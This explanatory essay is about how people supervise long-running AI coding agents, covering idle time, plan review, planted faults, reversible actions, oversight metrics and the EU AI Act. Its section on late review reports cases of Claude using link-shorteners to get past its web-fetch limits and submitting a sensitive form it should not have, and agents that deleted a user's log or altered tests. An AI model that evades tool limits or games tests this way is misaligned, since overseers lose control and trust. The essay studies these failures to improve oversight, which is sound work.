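In the logs that Zhu and colleagues collected, agents spent about 90% of the time in Claude sessions and 94% in Codex sessions waiting for people, counting every gap. Only about one wait in 20 lasted more than an hour, but those waits made up roughly 90% of the waiting time. Without them, the share falls to about 51% for Claude and 58% for Codex. Anthropic's employees kept agents waiting for a larger share of the time than Zhu and colleagues did if Anthropic's figure excludes long breaks, but a smaller share if it includes nights.

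A high share doesn't mean people are neglecting their agents, either. Suppose a developer has five sessions, and each works for two minutes and then needs a two-minute visit. Going round all five takes ten minutes, so the developer is always busy, but each agent works for only two minutes in every ten and spends the other 80% of the time waiting for a visit or receiving one. The formula gives a fan-out of two here, so three of the five sessions add nothing to the total work the agents do.

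### Reading everything, and managing the agents

The reading estimate varies widely between departments. According to figures from the report cited in Lorin Hochstein's *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026), a week's output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, too much for two people to get through in a week even if they read day and night.

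No one needs to read all of an agent's output, much of which consists of commands, progress notes and drafts it later replaced. The estimate may even include text that users can't see. Zhu and colleagues explain that the output counts in Claude Code's own logs include the model's reasoning, which the logs store in encrypted form. But the estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, which suits ordinary prose, and checking a contract or code takes much longer. The estimated hours can therefore be more than a person needs to read everything that matters, but less than they need to review it properly.

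Even a single agent can write six to nine times as fast as its user can read, at least while it isn't waiting for a tool. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an adult reads about 5.3.

*Meta-work* is work on managing agents rather than on the task itself. The classifier counted sessions in which employees wrote reusable instructions for Claude, planned or reviewed work for other agents, built dashboards and monitoring, or documented how to work with agents. Hochstein reports that infrastructure staff had the highest share, at 29%.

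The rise from 10% to 22% shows that employees were using a larger share of their sessions to organise agents, but not how much they supervised them. An engineer who spends an hour reading an agent's changes without opening a chat isn't counted, while one who asks Claude to build a dashboard is, even if nobody ever looks at it. The figure also counts sessions rather than hours, and a one-line summary gives the classifier little information.

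Anthropic's researchers looked for a decline in code quality by comparing code written by agents with code the same person had written by hand in the same month and folder. They found no difference in how often developers deleted or reversed the two. This is reassuring about obvious faults, but the test can miss defects that nobody notices. The comparison also can't show whether people reviewed less carefully when they had more agents running, because it doesn't separate busy supervisors from less busy ones.

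### Does it matter if agents wait?

Hochstein points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Whether it matters depends on the cost of waiting. An idle session costs very little, whereas an engineer's hour is expensive. If human attention is the bottleneck, more agent output will mainly lengthen the queue of work for people to check. At the company that He and colleagues studied, output doubled while the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month.

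A company could easily cut the 80% of time that agents spend waiting by having its staff answer faster, but the staff might do that by reading less. People may spend some of the waiting time checking the work and some of it in meetings or at lunch. The percentage doesn't distinguish between these, so it would be a poor target for managers who care about supervision.

Waiting matters when someone needs the result soon, or when one agent can't start until another has an answer. But it's hard to tell which of the agents' requests are urgent. An engineer quoted in the report compared them to children who sound as alarmed about opening a juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein says agents can't judge when to interrupt because they have no good model of what the engineer is doing or trying to achieve. A trivial question from a single agent wastes a minute of the user's time, but a user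 supervising seven agents may answer the trivial question first while an agent with a serious problem waits.

### Keeping up with more agents

Long and colleagues tested whether better tools help with this. Their program, ParallelPilot, adds a screen for planning which tasks depend on each other, a log for each agent, and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers worked on short, matched sets of coding tasks with several agents, once with the program and once without it.

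With the program, the developers completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and, at their busiest, supervised an average of one more agent. They also reported less effort keeping track of the agents and less context switching, and 14 of the 16 preferred it to their usual setup. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent that needed it. Long and colleagues conclude that making parallel work easier to follow doesn't by itself make it easier to verify or correct.

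These are the developers' own impressions of their control, and 16 people may be too few to detect a modest improvement. The higher completion rate also doesn't show whether they caught more faults. If they handled an extra agent by checking the others less closely, the study would still have recorded a gain.

The experiment compared two ways of supervising several agents, so it can't show what people lose by going from one agent to several. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants, who accepted many wrong answers from web agents, also had three tasks running at once, but nobody did the same tasks one at a time for comparison. Neither study varied the length of the runs. Researchers could give people one, three or six agents, plant the same faults in each agent's work, and set the runs to last either five or 30 minutes. If people caught a smaller share of faults with six agents, even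 when the runs were long enough to leave time to check on every agent, the fan-out formula would overstate how many agents a person can effectively supervise.

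## Ways to keep people supervising long runs

A developer with several long runs in progress can't watch them all or read everything they produce. Two remedies described earlier, checkpoints at calculated points and a side panel that lists the agent's choices, saved time or kept people involved, but neither experiment showed that people caught more faults. Other remedies involve people when they can change more, such as before the run begins, or give them longer to act on what they find.

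### Reviewing the plan first

If an agent writes a plan before it starts, the developer can correct misunderstandings before leaving it to run. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system that shows its plan as a list of steps the user can edit. Its designers expected users to add what they already knew about the task, and sometimes to plan better than the agent. They also expected that people who had agreed on a plan could watch the run less closely.

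*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested plan review with 248 people recruited online. An agent running on GPT-3.5 planned six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans had a flaw. About half of the participants could edit the plans, while the others had to accept them. About half of each group then checked every action and could correct it, and the rest let the agent work alone. The table shows how often the agent ended with a correct result.

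| | Agent worked alone | Participant checked each action |
|---|---|---|
| Participant had to accept the plan | 54% | 53% |
| Participant could edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

These overall differences may be due to chance, but nothing here suggests that editing the plan and then leaving the agent alone helped. Editing slightly lowered the plans' average quality, from 3.8 to 3.6 or 3.7 on a five-point scale, and all three correct plans lost points.

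Editing did improve one flawed plan, which put two currency exchanges into a single step although the agent could carry out only one action per step. The agent never completed this task with the original plan, but it succeeded for 10% to 13% of the people who could edit the plan. Most people did not notice the flaws. Among those who couldn't edit, 79% to 97% trusted each flawed plan to give a correct outcome.

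Someone who approves a plan and leaves will miss faults in how the agent carries it out. Even with the highest-quality plans, the agent got the right result only two thirds of the time. In a travel task, the plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. It succeeded for 22% to 23% of the people who checked each action and for 3% to 6% of those who didn't.

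The participants worked on other people's tasks with an old model and had to learn the rules for writing plans. A developer who knows the invoicing code should do better. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they saw, but the experiment shows that people can change a plan without improving it.

In the invoice repair, the plan might be "find the cause, fix it, run the tests", and the developer would have no reason to object. A more useful plan would also list what the agent must leave alone, such as the expected totals in existing tests. After the run, the developer would have to check the actual changes against that rule, because departing from an agreed plan was one of the common failures in the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected.

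### Agents that stop to ask

An agent that asks a question can bring the user back for a decision without requiring them to watch. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted in 7.1%.

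A model also sorted the reasons why Claude stopped. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to seek approval in 11%. It stopped to get test results or diagnostic information in another 21%, and to get passwords or other access in 12%. Users could avoid some of these last two kinds of stops, which make up a third of the total, by giving the agent what it needs before they leave.

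Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures. Complex tasks also leave more details unspecified, so an agent could ask twice as many questions and still miss the important ones. Researchers could test whether an agent asks when it needs to by leaving a necessary fact out of some instructions, then counting how often the agent asks for it and how often it asks when nothing is missing.

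An agent won't ask about a step it doesn't treat as doubtful, so its questions can't reveal a fault there. In the invoice repair, the agent might ask which tax table applies and then change the test without asking. A developer who has just answered a sensible question may trust the rest of the work more.

Like a permission prompt, a question stops the run if nobody is there to answer. To avoid this, the agent could start by asking every question it can foresee. When a mistake would be easy to undo, it could instead choose an answer, record the assumption and continue, though this gives the user one more thing to check at the end.

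### Splitting the work into pieces

Developers can also keep track of an agent's work by handing it over in smaller pieces. In *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 developers at Microsoft use the agent in Cursor, a code editor. The developers worked on 33 open issues (reported bugs and requested features) in projects they had contributed to before. Some gave the agent a whole issue at once, while others divided it into smaller tasks and moved on only when they were satisfied with each result.

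| | Whole issue at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Issues resolved | 38% | 83% |
| Average prompts per issue | 7.0 | 11.0 |
| Issues for which the developer read existing code | 60% | 83% |

The developers chose their own method, so the difference could reflect which issues they picked for each. However, one developer said they trusted the agent with self-contained issues and guided it through those that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, the people who worked step by step had the harder issues and still resolved more of them.

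Any kind of active involvement might help, so working in small pieces may not be why these developers did better. Developers who wrote some of the code themselves resolved 11 of 14 issues, compared with 5 of 15 for those who wrote none. Those who gave the agent expert knowledge of the project also did better. Kumar and colleagues caution against general conclusions because the study covered so few issues. The agent also ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which current models have long surpassed.

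The study also counted an issue as resolved when the developer was satisfied with the fix. A developer could be satisfied with a fix that had a defect they hadn't noticed, so the 83% doesn't show that these developers caught more faults. There is some evidence that people lose track of longer stretches of work. The developers stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of shorter ones. One developer was uncomfortable with edits they couldn't track.

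Working step by step takes away much of the freedom of a long run. The developers followed the agent live for 84% of their prompts. If each of 11 prompts started five minutes of work, a developer would have to come back every five minutes for almost an hour.

An agent could instead split its work into separate changes, each with its own tests, and start on the next while the first waits for review. The developer could then leave, but a fault in the first change might spread to the others before anyone reviewed it. Reviewing each change separately can also miss faults in how the changes work together, so someone still has to test the combined result.

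### Planting faults on purpose

Reviewers of reliable agents see few serious faults and may stop expecting them. Airport security has the same problem, which many airports address with *threat image projection*. Software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of some real bags, and the screener has to respond as if the threat were real. The system then shows the screener whether they caught a projected item. Because the airport knows what the software inserted, it can count the misses, which it can't do for real weapons that got through.

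Planted threats may also improve performance. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave people short bursts of searches with many targets and feedback on every answer. These bursts helped people keep finding targets after the targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. Feedback may also have helped the participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment.

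A company could do the same with agents' work. If one change in 100 contains a serious fault and the company plants one in another five, reviewers will see faults six times as often. Anthropic's test of permission prompts did this safely, because only the text of the prompt was false. Planting a fault in finished code is riskier, because it becomes a real defect if the company fails to remove it before anyone uses the code.

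This method suits teams better than individuals because measuring one person takes a long time. A developer who reviews 44 changes a month would see about two planted faults in a month and 20 in nine months. If they caught 12 of the 20, their measured catch rate would be 60%, but their true rate could be from about 39% to 78%. Ninety such developers would see about 200 planted faults in one month, and a measured catch rate of 60% would then mean a true rate between about 53% and 67%.

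Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted faults instead of reviewing better. A deleted line is easy to plant, but writing an incorrect refund rule that looks sensible takes someone who knows the business. A reviewer who finds a planted fault might also stop looking, thinking it was the only one they were supposed to find.

### Making late review count

People who return late can still prevent harm if the agent has done nothing permanent. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, but if every action had that chance of being irreversible, a run of ten actions would include at least one irreversible action about 8% of the time, and a run of 100 about 55%. In practice, such actions probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers, and many coding runs have none.

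Companies can make some actions reversible by changing what the agent is allowed to do. It can draft an email but not send it, move a file to the trash instead of deleting it, or work on a copy of the database. In the invoice repair, the agent could prepare the four hundred invoices and the system could hold them until the next morning, which would give the developer the rest of the day to find the altered test.

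A delay before an agent acts has to outlast the user's absence. Only about one wait in 20 in Zhu and colleagues' logs exceeded an hour, so a one-hour hold would usually be long enough for the user to come back. It would help only if they also looked at the held action before the hold ended. Holding every action would create a new queue of approvals, which people might click through as they do with permission prompts, so delays work best for the few irreversible actions.

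An agent's commands are often harder to reverse than its edits to code. In one session that Kumar and colleagues watched, the agent ran unrequested tests and deleted the log the developer was reading. Another developer had to abandon an issue after a long series of commands from the agent corrupted the working environment. A sandbox contains this kind of damage, but Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance because each new capability needs configuring.

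Limits also fail when an agent gets around them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool, and others in which it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact, but users no longer control a form once it has been sent to an outside organisation. Deleting a leaked private file also doesn't undo the leak if someone has already read it.

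### A few weighty decisions

Long runs could improve supervision if they replaced many trivial decisions with a few that people take seriously. An agent that asks for approval 40 times in 25 minutes uses up the developer's attention on harmless commands, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts. If the same agent worked in a sandbox and came back with only the plan, a question about the tax table and the final changes, the developer could spend ten minutes on each. People may also continue to take requests seriously if the requests appear only when something important is at stake, as seems to happen with browser warnings.

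But each of the three decisions is harder, because the developer has been thinking about something else and lacks the understanding they would have gained by following the work. A mistake in any of them also affects more of the result. A developer who uses the free time to supervise seven agents instead of one will face 21 such decisions.

Three decisions also show the reviewer only part of what the agent did. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a reviewer catches 14% of faults when prompted about every action, and 40% of the faults they can see when making a weighty decision. These are close to the rates in Anthropic's test and in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, though the faults were too different for a real comparison. The reviewer would then catch more faults with three decisions only if those decisions let them see more than 35% of all faults. The developer would see the altered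 test only if their final review included the test files.

No experiment has directly compared frequent prompts with a few decisions. Researchers could give people the same long task with either 40 prompts or three decisions, plant the same faults in both versions, and count how many people stop the agent in time to prevent harm.

### Measuring whether supervision works

An organisation could check how well its people supervise by recording the share of planted faults they catch, the time between a fault and someone noticing it, and the share of the agent's output that anyone opens.

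The catch rate is the closest measure of effective supervision, provided that a catch means the person also corrected the fault or stopped the action. The share of changed files that reviewers open is much easier to measure, because software can log it for every run. It doesn't show that anyone read the files, but it does limit how many faults reading can catch. If reviewers open 30% of the changed files and the faults are spread evenly, reading can catch at most 30% of them.

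If reviewers open 30% of the files and catch 12% of the planted faults, they recognise about 40% of the faults in the files they open. Better training or clearer displays could raise the catch rate from 12% towards 30%. To raise it further, the company would have to get people to open more files, or direct them to the ones most likely to contain faults.

Time to notice is easy to misreport because some faults are never noticed. Suppose a company plants ten faults, and reviewers notice six of them after 2, 5, 9, 20, 45 and 120 minutes. The median for those six is about 15 minutes, but half of the ten faults went unnoticed for more than 45 minutes, including four that were never noticed. Whether 45 minutes is too long depends on when the harm becomes permanent. That delay would be acceptable for invoices held until morning, but too long for invoices sent immediately.

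Any of these figures can become less useful once it is made a target. Employees who need to raise the share of output they open can click through more files, and managers can raise the catch rate by planting easier faults. Comparing catch rates by length of run would show whether people catch fewer faults in longer runs, which none of the usage data described so far can show. The company would have to plant comparable faults in short and long runs, because people tend to give agents different work in each.

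Researchers and AI companies have begun to propose public measures too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for how far AI has automated AI research and whether human oversight can keep pace. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three public measurements: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power.

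Anthropic defines the second measurement as its ability to oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems, and it has published a snapshot of all three measurements from inside the company. A catch rate would also measure whether the overseer recognises a harmful action.

Anthropic also plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organisations to check safety practices, report incidents and follow the measurements, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. What outsiders can establish depends partly on their access. Under an earlier arrangement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, only on the company's internal report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto or redact it but redacted nothing, and the reviewers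 changed none of their conclusions before publication.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for signs of malfunction, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The Act also calls for overseers to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

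These duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk, while one that repairs invoicing software generally would not. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring and credit scoring. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to start dates of 2 December 2027 for these uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

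Article 14 mostly leaves open how people should oversee a system, and doesn't require them to approve every action. Anthropic favors this kind of flexibility, arguing that compulsory approval would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. The flexibility also makes effective oversight harder to verify. The Article sets no minimum catch rate and no limit on how long a fault may go unnoticed. Users of Claude Code can pause or stop the agent at any time, as the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry notes, but that doesn't help a developer who is in a meeting and doesn't know that anything is wrong.
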